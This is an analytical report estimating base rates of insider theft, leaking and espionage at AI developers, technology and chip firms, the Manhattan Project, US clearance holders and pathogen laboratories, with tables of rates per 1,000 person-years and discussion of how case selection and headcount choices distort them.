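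By late November prosecutors said they knew of no evidence that he had spied, worked for a foreign government or taken trade secrets. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports that Judge Alex Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond at the latest hearing, on 24 November. A prosecutor told the court that investigators had found 540 recordings on one of his devices, including dozens of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer. His lawyer expects most or all of the government's concerns to prove illusory. The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

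If the recordings are what prosecutors say they are, the secret recording may have gone undetected for much longer than the two days between when the device was installed and when it was found. Investigators recovered no files from the memory card in the recorder behind the television, so the 540 recordings came from somewhere else, and their dates are not public.

OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. He had access to the building but no permission to use the conference room, so the group with access to conversations in that room may have included nearly everyone with a badge.

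### Dismissals, contractors and customers

In April 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI had dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. No court has examined the claim. Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June that he had sent three outside researchers a document on preparing for advanced AI, to get their comments, after checking it for sensitive material. He said sharing ideas this way was normal at the company. OpenAI objected to a passage about planning for highly capable AI by 2027 or 2028, which it considered confidential.

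Aschenbrenner also said that he had earlier been warned for sending board members a memo criticising the company's security. OpenAI denied that raising those concerns had led to his dismissal. If his account is right, the incident was a disagreement over what counted as confidential and hardly resembles an engineer secretly copying chip designs. A count of "leaks" would include the incident whichever account is right.

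The Anthropic case is even less clear. Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of its hacking abilities. Fortune reported on 23 April 2026 that a group of users had reached the model, reportedly by guessing its location. Bloomberg had reported that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and used access that came with the job. If so, only that member was an insider. Sending questions to a model on someone else's servers does not give users its weights, although Fortune's headline used the word "leaked".

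In January 2024, the weights of a model made by Mistral, a French developer, appeared on the website Hugging Face under an unfamiliar name, and users noticed how much the model resembled Mistral's work. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an "over-enthusiastic" employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed and watermarked copy of an older model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights. The leak is consistent with that finding because Mistral had given the customer the file.

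### How many people were at risk

No developer publishes a consistent series of headcounts, so the denominator combines scattered figures with guesses. OpenAI's headcounts are the best known. It had about 375 people in January 2023, about 770 that November and about 4,500 in March 2026, when the Financial Times reported that it planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year. Meta's main AI division had slightly under 3,000 people after it cut 600 jobs in October 2025. Most of the other entries below are rough assumptions about the average number of staff in each year.

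| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Person-years to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 550 | 1,500 | 3,000 | 5,500 | 10,100 |
| Anthropic | 200 | 600 | 1,700 | 4,000 | 6,200 |
| xAI | 20 | 400 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4,300 |
| Google DeepMind | 2,500 | 4,500 | 6,000 | 6,500 | 19,000 |
| Meta's AI staff | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 8,800 |
| Total | 4,270 | 9,000 | 15,700 | 21,000 | about 48,200 |

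The last column counts eleven-twelfths of 2026. The rows for Google DeepMind and xAI are the least certain. Google DeepMind's boundaries with the rest of Google have moved, and xAI's total depends heavily on whether it includes the many people xAI employed to label and write training data.

Several of the listed cases do not match this denominator. ByteDance and Mistral are outside the five developers. The Mythos case reportedly involved a contractor's worker, and the headcounts cover only employees. Ding's case is the most awkward omission because it is the only one that led to a conviction. He worked on Google's data-centre software, outside Google DeepMind, so counting him would require adding colleagues with similar access to the denominator. Meta's dismissals for leaks are also left out because they covered the whole company, not just its AI staff.

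### Two crude rates

That leaves one admitted case, Li's, and only if xAI has described the admission accurately. One incident in 48,200 person-years is 0.021 per 1,000.

Including allegations raises the count to six: Li, the second xAI engineer, the change to Grok's instructions, Alfozan and the two researchers whom OpenAI dismissed. The researchers count as two incidents because no public account ties them to the same disclosure. This raises the rate sixfold, to 0.12 per 1,000 person-years. For a developer with 3,000 staff, the lower rate means one incident about every 16 years and the higher rate one about every two years and eight months.

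Both figures change a great deal with small changes in the count:

| Change | Proved or admitted, per 1,000 person-years | Including allegations, per 1,000 person-years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.021 | 0.12 |
| Remove Li | 0 | 0.10 |
| Add Ding, with no extra staff | 0.041 | 0.15 |
| Add Ding and 5,000 Google infrastructure staff | 0.029 | 0.10 |
| Remove xAI | 0 | 0.07 |
| Remove OpenAI | 0.026 | 0.08 |
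| Remove Google DeepMind | 0.034 | 0.21 |

The figure of 5,000 infrastructure staff is an assumption, used to show how much the denominator matters. Adding Ding alone doubles the lower rate, but adding a plausible group of his colleagues as well leaves it only about 40% above the original. The higher rate falls when both are added, because the extra staff lower it by more than the one extra case raises it.

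Errors in the headcounts also affect the rates. If the true total were a third higher or lower than 48,200, the rate including allegations would be 0.09 or 0.19. Dropping a single company can change that rate by about as much. The lower rate is less reliable still, because it depends on a single case and would be zero without it. A formal calculation of uncertainty would give a range even for zero cases, but it would not correct for how these cases became public.

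### Why these cases became public

xAI accounts for three of the six incidents but only about 9% of the person-years. Its own rate is 0.7 per 1,000, against 0.3 at OpenAI and zero at the other three developers. xAI's staff may be less loyal, but the company also has more reason to sue. Musk helped to found OpenAI, fell out with its leaders and was already suing them when Li resigned to go there. A company whose engineer leaves with files for a friendly firm, or for a university, might settle for their return and a promise to delete the copies, and no outsider would hear of it.

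Companies also choose what to announce. OpenAI posted about the hidden recorder on 13 October 2026, the day the prosecutors' complaint became public, and presented the case as an example of how AI can help with security. A reporter revealed the 2024 dismissals, which reflected less well on the company.

Prosecutors select cases too. A suspected link to China or Saudi Arabia brings in the FBI's counterintelligence staff and leads to a press release, whereas a similar act on behalf of an American competitor may end in a civil suit or a lawyer's letter. The list is therefore poor evidence of which nationalities or motives are common among insiders. In both of the criminal cases here, the claim of a foreign connection attracted attention, but the courts have not so far borne it out. A judge dismissed Ding's espionage convictions, and prosecutors never charged Alfozan with spying.

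The count for recent years is also likely to grow. About 72% of the person-years come from 2025 and 2026, because the developers expanded quickly. Google took 19 months to discover what Ding was doing. An employee who began copying files in summer 2026 and stayed hidden for as long would not appear in any list until early 2028, although the person-years already include his time at the company.

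## Thefts and leaks at technology and chip firms

Older technology companies have longer records than AI developers, and for a few groups of their staff, both the number of people who offended and the number who could have are public. The best example is Apple's self-driving car project. *Engineer admits stealing Apple Car trade secrets before trying to flee* (Hearing, 2022) dates the project from 2014, and Apple abandoned it in early 2024. Apple tracked which employees it had told about the project, and prosecutors later included the number in court papers.

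### Apple's car project

US prosecutors have charged three former members of Apple's self-driving car project with stealing trade secrets. Zhang Xiaolang pleaded guilty to one count in August 2022, and in February 2024 a judge sentenced him to 120 days in prison. According to The Star's *Ex-Apple engineer sentenced to four months for trade secrets theft* (2024), prosecutors accused him of downloading a 25-page document with drawings of a circuit board to his wife's computer while he prepared to join a Chinese electric car maker.

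Apple's investigators allegedly caught Jizhong Chen taking photographs at work and found sensitive documents on his personal computer. He pleaded not guilty, and his case was still pending in February 2024, according to NTD's *Chinese-Born Ex-Apple Engineer Sentenced to 4 Months for Stealing Trade Secrets* (2024).

Weibao Wang is in China and has not stood trial. The indictment, *United States of America v. Weibao Wang* (US Department of Justice, 2023), accuses him of taking the Apple project's entire source code in August 2016, five months after he joined, and more files around his departure in April 2018. Apple noticed in about May 2018, when it reviewed logs of access to the project's databases. If he did first take files in August 2016, he went undetected for about 21 months. Agents searched his home on 27 June 2018, and he flew to Guangzhou that night. The grand jury did not indict him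 until April 2023, so someone counting prosecutions a year earlier would have found two cases instead of three.

According to the indictment, around April 2018 Apple had "disclosed" the project to about 5,000 of its more than 135,000 full-time employees, and about 2,700 of those could open at least one of the project's databases. Cult of Mac quotes the same figures from the FBI's 2018 complaint against Zhang. According to that complaint, disclosed employees had to request database access separately unless Apple had designated them "core" employees. Fortune (2019) reported that the complaint against Chen put the number of core employees at 1,200.

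Five years, from the start of 2014 to the end of 2018, cover nearly all of the alleged copying. Each group then gives a different rate:

| Group | People | Person-years | Charged, per 1,000 person-years | Convicted, per 1,000 person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | 5,000 | 25,000 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Database access | 2,700 | 13,500 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Core | 1,200 | 6,000 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

The right denominator depends on what the rate is for. To estimate how often people with access to valuable files steal them, 0.22 is the better figure, because employees without database access had much less to take. For secrets that someone could give away in conversation, the denominator should be the whole disclosed group. The core group is too narrow, because Fortune describes Chen as a core employee but the indictment of Wang says only that he had broad access to the databases.

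Three cases are too few to show that people with database access were more likely to steal. That group made up 54% of the disclosed staff, so even if everyone on the project had been equally likely to steal, there would have been about a one-in-six chance that all three thieves came from it.

A planner can apply a rate only to a group similar to the one it came from. The rates of 0.12 and 0.22 per 1,000 employees are both based on the same 0.6 cases a year at Apple, but the 0.22 rate uses a smaller group of employees. Applying it to all 5,000 disclosed employees would predict 1.1 cases a year, almost twice the actual number.

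The person-years are also rough, because 5,000 and 2,700 are counts from a single month. If the number of people with database access grew steadily from zero in 2014 to 2,700 in 2018, the average was about 1,350 and the rate doubles to 0.44. Extending the period to the end of the project would lower the rate to 0.11, assuming 2,700 people for ten years and no further prosecutions.

Selection also affects this rate. Apple has run many secret projects, and this one attracts attention because three of its members were charged. The rate across all its secret projects would almost certainly be lower.

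### Dismissals for leaks and data misuse

Companies punish far more people than prosecutors charge. An internal Google document, which Vice's *Leaked Document Says Google Fired Dozens of Employees for Data Misuse* made public, covers dismissals for abusing access to the company's tools or data. TechSpot's *Google fired dozens of employees for data misuse, accessing private user information* gives the yearly numbers as 18, 26 and 36. The rates below divide them by the average headcount of Google's parent company, Alphabet, from its annual reports:

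| Year | Dismissals | Average staff | Per 1,000 person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 18 | 89,000 | 0.20 |
| 2019 | 26 | 109,000 | 0.24 |
| 2020 | 36 | 127,000 | 0.28 |
| All three | 80 | 325,000 | 0.25 |

Dismissals at Google doubled in two years, but the rate rose by only about 40% because the company was hiring quickly. CPO Magazine's *Leaked Documents Indicate Google Fired Dozens for Data Misuse* puts the share of staff dismissed each year at 0.04%, based on an estimated workforce of 100,000. Given Alphabet's larger headcounts, that figure is too high for all three years and about double the share for 2018.

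In 2020, 86% of the allegations concerned mishandling confidential information, such as sending internal files to outsiders, and 10% concerned misuse of systems, which can include looking up users' data. Some of the people accused of mishandling information may have been careless rather than disloyal. An engineer who emails himself a design document to work at home breaks the same rule as one who emails it to a competitor. But the count leaves out people who resigned before Google finished investigating them.

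Apple told its staff in a 2018 memo that it had caught 29 leakers the previous year and that 12 of them were arrested. The memo leaked to Bloomberg, and Fortune ran Bloomberg's report as *Apple Warns Employees to Stop Leaking Information to Media* (2018). If all 29 were among Apple's roughly 120,000 employees, the rate would be 0.24 per 1,000, almost the same as Google's. But BGR's *Leaked Anti-Leaking Memo Says Apple Had 12 Employees Arrested Last Year* reports that those caught included contractors and people in Apple's supply chain, although its headline describes all 12 people arrested as employees. Apple's suppliers employ more than a million people, and including them in the denominator brings the rate below 0.03. Without a breakdown of the 29, nobody can calculate a rate for Apple's own staff.

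Meta dismissed about 20 people for leaking in early 2025 (Shibu, 2025, *Meta Says It Has Fired 20 Employees For Leaking Information*). Meta had about 74,000 employees, so the rate is 0.27 per 1,000 if the investigation covered one year's leaks. Meta did not say what period it covered, so the similarity to Google's figure may be a coincidence. A spokesperson told Quartz that the company expected more dismissals and that its policy forbids leaking "no matter the intent".

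Convictions are far rarer than dismissals. Two former Google engineers, Anthony Levandowski and Linwei Ding, have well-known convictions for trade-secret thefts committed between 2015 and 2023. President Trump pardoned Levandowski in 2021, and Ding is appealing. Alphabet's staff accumulated about a million person-years over those nine years, so the two cases give a rate of 0.002 per 1,000 person-years, less than a hundredth of the dismissal rate. A thorough search of court records might turn up more convictions, but it would have to find about 250 to match the dismissal rate.

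Much of the gap comes from the legal test. To convict Wang, prosecutors would have to prove that the files were trade secrets, that he meant someone other than Apple to profit from them, and that he knew this would harm Apple. To dismiss an employee, a manager only has to be satisfied that the employee broke company policy. Forwarding an internal memo to a reporter usually breaks company policy but is often not a crime.

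The employer also has reasons to keep quiet. Firing the employee ends their access the same day, while a prosecution can take years, as Zhang's did, and if it goes to trial the company may have to describe in open court how its security failed.

Civil suits fall between firing and prosecution in severity, and many end without a finding. JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI’s hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* (2026) reports that Apple sued the chip start-up Rivos in 2022 and settled in 2024, and that Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, settled with Uber in 2018. The Waymo suit concerned files taken by Levandowski, who would be missing from a count of proven thefts if not for the later criminal case.

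The largest current suit shows how much a rate can depend on the population chosen. Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees, Chang Liu and Tang Tan, in July 2026. In August it said that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information when they left for OpenAI, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. By 1 December it was alleging the theft of at least 481 trade secrets, according to Mekelburg's *Apple alleges OpenAI stole 481 trade secrets, flags hardware chief's role*. OpenAI (2026) denies having or wanting any of Apple's secrets, and it has countersued, accusing Apple of stealing OpenAI's.

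Anadolu's *Could Apple's lawsuit become OpenAI's biggest legal threat?* reports that, according to Apple, more than 400 of its former employees work at OpenAI. If all 13 accusations were true, about 32 of every 1,000 people who made the move would be offenders. The rate would be 0.026 per 1,000 person-years across Apple's whole workforce of about 165,000 over three years. Both figures depend on one litigant's claims, so neither is a measured rate. The comparison does suggest watching departures closely. Zhang, Wang and former xAI engineer Xuechen Li all had their next job in mind by the time they allegedly copied files.

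### Chip makers in Taiwan and South Korea

Chip makers resemble AI developers in that a few thousand engineers hold process knowledge that competitors and governments badly want. On 27 April 2026, a Taiwanese court convicted several people of stealing secrets of the 2-nanometre manufacturing process at TSMC, the world's largest contract chip maker. Chen Li-ming, who had left TSMC for the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese equipment supplier, received ten years. The Taipei Times (2026) reports that three other engineers, Chen Wei-chieh, Wu Ping-chun and Ko Yi-ping, received six, three and two years respectively, and that the ruling can be appealed.

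The judge believed that Chen Li-ming had used his friendships with former colleagues to get the material, according to an AP report carried by Good Morning America. He photographed and copied it to help Tokyo Electron improve its bids to supply TSMC. Taiwan News reports that the court gave a Tokyo Electron employee a suspended sentence and the company a suspended fine of NT$150 million.

Only the three engineers who worked at TSMC clearly count as its insiders. Chen Li-ming was by then working for a supplier, but he would be a fourth if that job gave him authorised access to TSMC's systems or premises. Adnkronos' *Ex-Worker at Tokyo Electron Taiwan Unit Guilty of Info Theft* (2026) reports that the ruling dates his conduct from 2023 to 2025. TSMC's workforce totalled about 240,000 person-years over those three years, so three insiders give a rate of 0.0125 per 1,000 person-years.

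That rate is low because most of TSMC's staff never see the details of its newest process. The size of the 2-nanometre group is not public, but if we guess that 5,000 people had access throughout, the rate would be 0.2, close to the figure for Apple's databases.

South Korean police uncovered 179 technology leaks nationwide in 2025 and arrested 378 people, only six of whom they held in detention. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China linked to over half of Korea's outbound technology leaks last year* (2026), current or former employees were responsible for 148 of the cases. Only 33 of the leaks involved attempts to move technology abroad, 18 of them to China.

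South Korea has about 22 million employees, so 148 cases come to 0.007 per 1,000 person-years. As with the American court cases in the CERT collection, the denominator includes many people who have no technology to leak.

Small and medium-sized companies had 155 cases, and large companies had 24. The newspaper attributes the high number at smaller companies to weak security and poorer working conditions. But smaller companies employ about 80% of Korean workers, so they had only about 1.6 times as many cases per employee as large companies.

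The police totals are weak evidence on whether theft is increasing. The 179 cases in 2025 were up from 123 in 2024 and were the most since the National Office of Investigation opened in 2021, according to Bizhankook. But there were slightly more suspects in 2019 (381) than in 2025, according to Asia Economy's *Technology Leaks to China and the US Increase*. Lee's *Police Launch Special Crackdown on 'Industrial Technology Overseas Leakage Offenders'* reports that police handled 618 cases over the five years to 2020, or about 124 a year, almost the same as in 2024. Police also ran special crackdowns in 2021 and 2022, and more detectives will find more cases even if theft hasn't increased.

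South Korea's National Intelligence Service counts semiconductor leaks separately, which allows a better calculation. The agency detected 107 leaks of industrial technology to other countries from 2021 to 2025, 40 of which involved semiconductors, according to The Korea Times' *Nearly 4 in 10 Korean industrial technology leaks involve semiconductors* (2026). The Korean chip industry employs roughly 180,000 people, which gives 900,000 person-years over the five years and a rate of 0.04 leaks per 1,000 person-years. These are detected cases, not convictions, and some may involve no insider. A case can also involve several people. Police arrested about two people per case in 2025, so the number of offenders could be twice as high.

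Many of the agency's 107 cases are probably also among the 103 overseas leaks that police counted in the same five years, so adding the two counts would overstate the total.

### Twitter and Saudi Arabia

In most of these cases, someone wanted a better job or a commercial advantage. Saudi Arabia, by contrast, recruited two Twitter employees to get information about its critics.

Ahmad Abouammo managed Twitter's relations with prominent users in the Middle East. Prosecutors showed that he looked up private details of accounts that criticised Saudi Arabia in return for a luxury watch from a Saudi official and at least $300,000. A jury convicted him in August 2022 of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent, among other charges, and a judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison. An appeals court upheld the convictions in December 2024 but ordered a new sentence. His further appeal concerned only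 a charge of falsifying records.

Prosecutors say the other employee, Ali Alzabarah, looked up more than 6,000 accounts in 2015. He was an engineer who kept the site running, and he had no work reason to read users' personal data. He flew to Saudi Arabia a day after Twitter confronted him, and no court has tried him.

Twitter had about 38,000 person-years from 2012 to 2021, and two people were charged, which gives a rate of 0.05 per 1,000 person-years. Counting only 2014 and 2015, when the known acts took place, reduces the total to about 7,000 person-years and raises the rate to 0.29. Both rates are too high for technology companies in general, since Twitter is counted only because Saudi Arabia succeeded there, and most companies of its size have no known case.

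AI developers can learn more from the Twitter case about access than about how often insiders are recruited. A foreign government can choose its target and will look for the employee who is easiest to reach, so the risk at a company with valuable secrets may depend more on how many approaches its staff receive than on how honest they generally are. Twitter let an engineer open accounts he did not need to see, which made recruiting him more rewarding.

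### Staff who misuse computing power

People with access to large computers may also be tempted to use them for private gain. In 2014 the inspector general of the US National Science Foundation reported that a researcher had mined bitcoin on supercomputers at two universities. The coins were worth $8,000 to $10,000, and the computing time cost more than $150,000. An IT contractor at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, later earned about A$9,400 by mining on its supercomputers, which cost the agency about A$76,000. A court gave him a 15-month sentence to serve in the community. In 2018 Russian authorities detained engineers at the nuclear weapons laboratory in Sarov for trying to mine bitcoin on its supercomputer, and a court fined one of them the following year.

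In the American and Australian cases, the owner lost between eight and nineteen times what the insider gained, so mining on such machines is profitable only for someone who isn't paying for them.

Nobody appears to have published a rate for this kind of misuse. CSIRO has more than 5,000 staff, so one case in ten years would be about 0.02 per 1,000 person-years, but this again uses an organisation chosen because its case made the news. The denominator should also include the many outside researchers who use supercomputing centres, as they may outnumber the staff.

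Security companies publish figures on illicit cryptocurrency mining in cloud systems, but these mostly concern outsiders who break in. In 2022, a jury convicted Paige Thompson, a former Amazon employee, of breaking into cloud customers' accounts and installing mining software. She counts as an outsider under the definition used here because she had left Amazon years before the break-ins and got in through badly configured security settings.

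### Rates by act and strength of evidence

| Act | Who counts | Population | Count | Rate per 1,000 person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Convicted | Alphabet, 2015–2023 | 2 people | 0.002 |
| Theft | Convicted, open to appeal | TSMC, 2023–2025 | 3 people | 0.01 |
| Theft | Convicted | Apple car project, database access | 1 person | 0.07 |
| Theft | Charged | Apple car project, all disclosed staff | 3 people | 0.12 |
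| Theft | Charged | Apple car project, database access | 3 people | 0.22 |
| Technology leaks | Police cases involving current or former staff | All Korean employees, 2025 | 148 cases | 0.007 |
| Technology leaks abroad | Detected by the intelligence service | Korean chip industry, 2021–2025 | 40 cases | 0.04 |
| Passing user data to a state | Charged, one of them convicted | Twitter, 2012–2021 | 2 people | 0.05 |
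| Data misuse and leaks | Dismissed | Google, 2018–2020 | 80 people | 0.25 |
| Leaks | Dismissed | Meta, one investigation | About 20 people | 0.27 |
| Misuse of computing power | Any | None with a suitable headcount | – | No rate |

The highest rate is more than 100 times the lowest, but differences in how the rates are calculated could produce a gap that large even if the workforces were about equally honest. At Google, counting dismissals instead of convictions raises the rate more than a hundredfold. At Apple, the three people charged come to about 0.005 per 1,000 across the whole company, and the rate is more than 40 times higher if the denominator includes only staff with database access.

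The crude rates for AI developers fall within this range, at 0.021 for proved or admitted cases and 0.12 when allegations are included. These rates combine lawsuits, dismissals and a criminal charge, and their denominators are whole workforces, so their similarity to any one row means little.

The most useful rate for an AI developer would be the number of people a company dismissed for deliberate theft or leaking, divided by the number who could reach its most valuable secrets. No company has published this rate. It could be well above 0.27 if the dismissals at Google and Meta were concentrated among staff with sensitive access, or below 0.27 if most involved ordinary employees who passed memos to reporters.

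## Rates in vetted workforces

Figures from Google or Meta may not apply to the people who guard an AI developer's model weights. There may be only a few hundred of them, and the company has picked them carefully, pays them well and has told them that what they guard is dangerous. Governments have employed people on somewhat similar terms since the 1940s in bomb laboratories, intelligence agencies, missile bases and laboratories that handle deadly pathogens, and they can investigate applicants far more thoroughly than a private company. The recorded rates of betrayal in these workforces range from about one per 1,000 person-years to less than one per million.

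### Soviet spies at Los Alamos

Historians have identified four Soviet sources on the staff of the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, where the Manhattan Project designed the American atomic bomb during the Second World War. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who came with the British team, confessed, and a British court convicted him in 1950. David Greenglass, an Army machinist, pleaded guilty in the United States the same year. Ted Hall, a physicist who was 19 when he offered to spy for the Soviet Union, never faced trial but admitted spying in the 1990s. Oscar Seborer, an engineer, left for the Soviet bloc in the early 1950s. The historians Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes published the case against him in 2019, and no court has tested it.

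The laboratory opened in spring 1943 with a few hundred people and had more than 2,000 by summer 1945. If it averaged 1,500 staff over those two and a half years, the total was 3,750 person-years, and four spies give a rate of 1.1 per 1,000 person-years. Including the soldiers, builders and service workers on the site might raise the average to 4,000 people and lower the rate to 0.4. Both rates are well above the 0.22 at which Apple staff with access to the car project's databases were charged. At a rate of 1.1, a developer with 3,000 staff would have about three new spies a year.

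Los Alamos is famous partly because spies succeeded there, so it has some of the same selection problem as the Twitter case. The problem is milder because an analyst in 1943 who wanted to study the country's most valuable secret would have chosen the same laboratory. Investigators also had an unusual source of evidence in Soviet intelligence cables, which American codebreakers read after the war and which exposed both Fuchs and Hall. The US government did not prosecute Hall because it did not want to reveal that it could read the cables, according to the essay *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*. Counting only convictions would omit both Hall and Seborer, which would halve the rate.

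Ideology was by far the most common motive among the project's spies. Fuchs had joined the German Communist Party because he thought the Social Democrats had failed to oppose Hitler effectively. He later took money from Soviet intelligence, but told his courier he did so to prove his loyalty. Hall thought that only the Soviet Union could be trusted with an atomic bomb, and that it should know about the American work so that nobody could blackmail it at a peace conference. According to the essay, money mattered less because spies risked execution or decades in prison, which would deter most people acting out of self-interest.

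Vetting could have uncovered warning signs about both Hall and Fuchs. Hall had been a communist and a labour organiser at university, and the Gestapo had pursued Fuchs for his work as a Communist Party activist. But the British had cleared Fuchs, and the Americans accepted their word. Many of the world's best physicists sympathised with the Soviet Union, then an ally, and the Manhattan Project was too urgent to reject them all. The FBI and Army intelligence shared responsibility for finding spies and were hostile to each other. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, later told Congress that his security staff had concentrated on preventing leaks and indiscretions, not on finding disloyal people.

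Security officials did catch others. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, officials learned in February 1943 that Soviet agents were approaching physicists at the University of California, Berkeley. They put the scientists under surveillance and, where possible, had them drafted into the military and posted away from sensitive work. In 1944 the project discharged a Berkeley scientist who had passed on information, and dismissed several people at its Chicago laboratory whom the FBI suspected of doing the same. These successes may have made officials overconfident. A once-missing page of the Army's official history, completed in December 1945, praised its agents' "skill and ingenuity" in espionage cases, the Federation of American Scientists reported, but the Army had not yet identified any of the four spies at Los Alamos.

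### Suspicions and leaks across the whole project

The same Army history gives totals for the entire Manhattan Project, which employed about 125,000 people at its peak in 1944. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*, the Army handled more than 1,500 cases of classified information reaching unauthorised people, about 200 suspected cases of sabotage and about 100 suspected cases of espionage. If staff averaged 80,000 over three years, or 240,000 person-years, the rates were about 6 leaks, 0.8 suspected cases of sabotage and 0.4 suspected cases of espionage per 1,000 person-years.

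None of the three is a rate of deliberate betrayal by insiders. Most of the leaks seem to have been accidental, and some involved no insider that anyone could find. In 1943, for example, several clergymen in the South preached about the energy in uranium-235, and investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. The sabotage cases were only suspicions. Smith, the historian of the Y-12 uranium plant at Oak Ridge, recounts that two former FBI agents went there to find out whether sabotage had made its first machines fail, and found no evidence that it had.

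The New York Times' *Espionage Threatened the Manhattan Project, Declassified Report Says* (2014) described 200 "acts of sabotage" and 100 "confirmed cases of espionage", although the Army had called both kinds of case suspected. Historians have identified only about ten Soviet sources on the project, so the newspaper's espionage figure is about ten times the known number. Ten sources in 240,000 person-years is a rate of about 0.04 per 1,000 person-years.

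The rate of spying at Los Alamos was about 25 times the rate for the whole Manhattan Project. Most of the project's employees built or ran factories without knowing what the factories were for, and had little to tell a foreign government. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* notes that senior staff were overrepresented among the spies.

### Americans with security clearances

The best long record of betrayal by vetted people comes from the US Defense Department's Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC). *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) analyses the centre's list of 209 Americans involved in espionage or related crimes. Most passed, or tried to pass, national defence information to a foreign government, but the list also includes people who leaked to the press, breached export controls or stole trade secrets.

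The 209 people include some who were never convicted because they defected, died before trial or received immunity. PERSEREC includes them if it judges the evidence to be clear. Only 138 of the 209 are known to have held a clearance when they began. Another 62 held none, and the status of the remaining nine is unknown. Dividing all 209 by the number of clearance holders would therefore make the rate about 50% too high. Of the 62 without clearances, 21 relied on an accomplice with access to classified material and 16 passed on only unclassified information.

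No official count of clearance holders covers the whole period. The number was about 4 million in the mid-1980s and again in 2015, with fewer in the 1990s. The table assumes a constant 3.5 million:

| Espionage began | Clearance holders on the list | Person-years | Per 1,000 person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 51 | 116 million | 0.0004 |
| 1980–1989 | 50 | 35 million | 0.0014 |
| 1990–2015 | 37 | 91 million | 0.0004 |
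| Whole period | 138 | 242 million | 0.0006 |

Herbig's account of the 1980s points to causes other than better vetting for the fall after 1989. An unusual number of young enlisted men offered secrets for money in the 1980s, and the authorities stopped 39% of all the decade's offenders before they passed on anything. Then the Soviet Union, the main customer, collapsed. Some people who began spying in the 2010s may also still be undiscovered.

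A later study from the same centre gives a similar figure. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) found 83 people who were arrested after November 1985 for removing Defense Department material without permission, and who had been convicted or pleaded guilty by the end of 2017. Nearly all were current or former service members, civilian staff or contractors. If the department and its contractors employed an average of 3.5 million people over those 32 years, the rate is 0.0007 per 1,000 a year. The similarity is weak confirmation, because many of the same spies appear in both studies, and the later one also counted people who took material without trying to pass it on.

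The rate at Los Alamos was nearly 2,000 times the rate for clearance holders. A developer with 3,000 staff would have three spies a year at the Los Alamos rate, but only one about every 600 years at the rate for clearance holders. Most of the gap is probably because people at Los Alamos had more valuable secrets. Millions of clearance holders repair vehicles, manage supplies or read routine reports that no foreign service would take much trouble to obtain. If only one in 100 had secrets worth a serious recruitment effort, and all the spies came from that group, its rate would be 0.06 per 1,000 people a year and the gap would shrink to about 20 times. The decrypted cables could account for some of the rest, since investigators have rarely had such good information about the other side's sources.

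### Nuclear weapons crews and pathogen laboratories

Military staff who work with American nuclear weapons face continuing checks as well as a clearance investigation. Under the Defense Department's Personnel Reliability Program, a commander certifies each person after a review of their medical and personnel records. Supervisors and colleagues must then report anything that makes them doubt the person's reliability, and the commander can suspend or remove the person from nuclear duties.

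In 1977 the programme covered about 119,000 people, and commanders removed almost 5,000 of them, or 42 per 1,000, according to Defense Department figures. The most common reason was drug abuse, which accounted for more than a quarter of removals. Others were alcohol, negligence, criminal convictions, contempt for the law, and physical or mental problems, none of which is betrayal. The programme is designed to remove people before they do harm, including a loyal missile technician whose drinking makes him dangerous near a warhead.

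Removals also depend on how strict the rules are. If the department had tolerated occasional marijuana use, there would have been fewer removals even if the crews had behaved the same way. An AI developer that started a similar programme should expect it to flag many people, nearly all of them innocent of theft or sabotage, and should not report the total as a count of insiders. The total could still help with staffing, since a company that suspends 4% of its weights team each year needs trained replacements.

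Reports from pathogen laboratories come closer to measuring theft. In the United States, the Federal Select Agent Program regulates work with dangerous microbes and toxins such as anthrax and ricin. Anyone who needs access must pass an FBI check of criminal, immigration and other records, and laboratories must report thefts, losses and accidental releases. Scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which helps run the programme, reviewed 727 of these reports from 2004 to 2010. Most concerned possible releases, such as spills, and none turned out to be a theft.

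If about 10,000 people had approval in a typical year, there were no confirmed thefts in 70,000 person-years. That is reassuring but does not show that the risk is negligible. A true rate of 0.04 thefts per 1,000 person-years would produce about three thefts on average over that period, but there would still be about a 6% chance of seeing none.

Theft of a microbe is also easy to miss. A scientist can take a speck from a flask and grow as much as he wants elsewhere, and the inventory will still be correct. Copying a file likewise leaves the original in place, so a developer can't conclude from intact weights that nobody has copied them.

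In autumn 2001, before the programme began to vet individuals, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores that killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, who had spent two decades working on anthrax vaccines. He died by suicide in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing charges, so no court has heard the case.

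The scientific evidence against Ivins is less certain than the FBI at first suggested. A National Academies committee reported in 2011 that the spores in the letters were genetically consistent with a flask in his care, but that science alone could not establish where they came from. The committee did not consider the rest of the evidence or judge whether he was guilty. A separate panel of psychiatrists and other experts, which accepted the FBI's conclusion, found that his history of mental illness and criminal behaviour should have kept him out of the laboratory, though he had passed the Army's checks.

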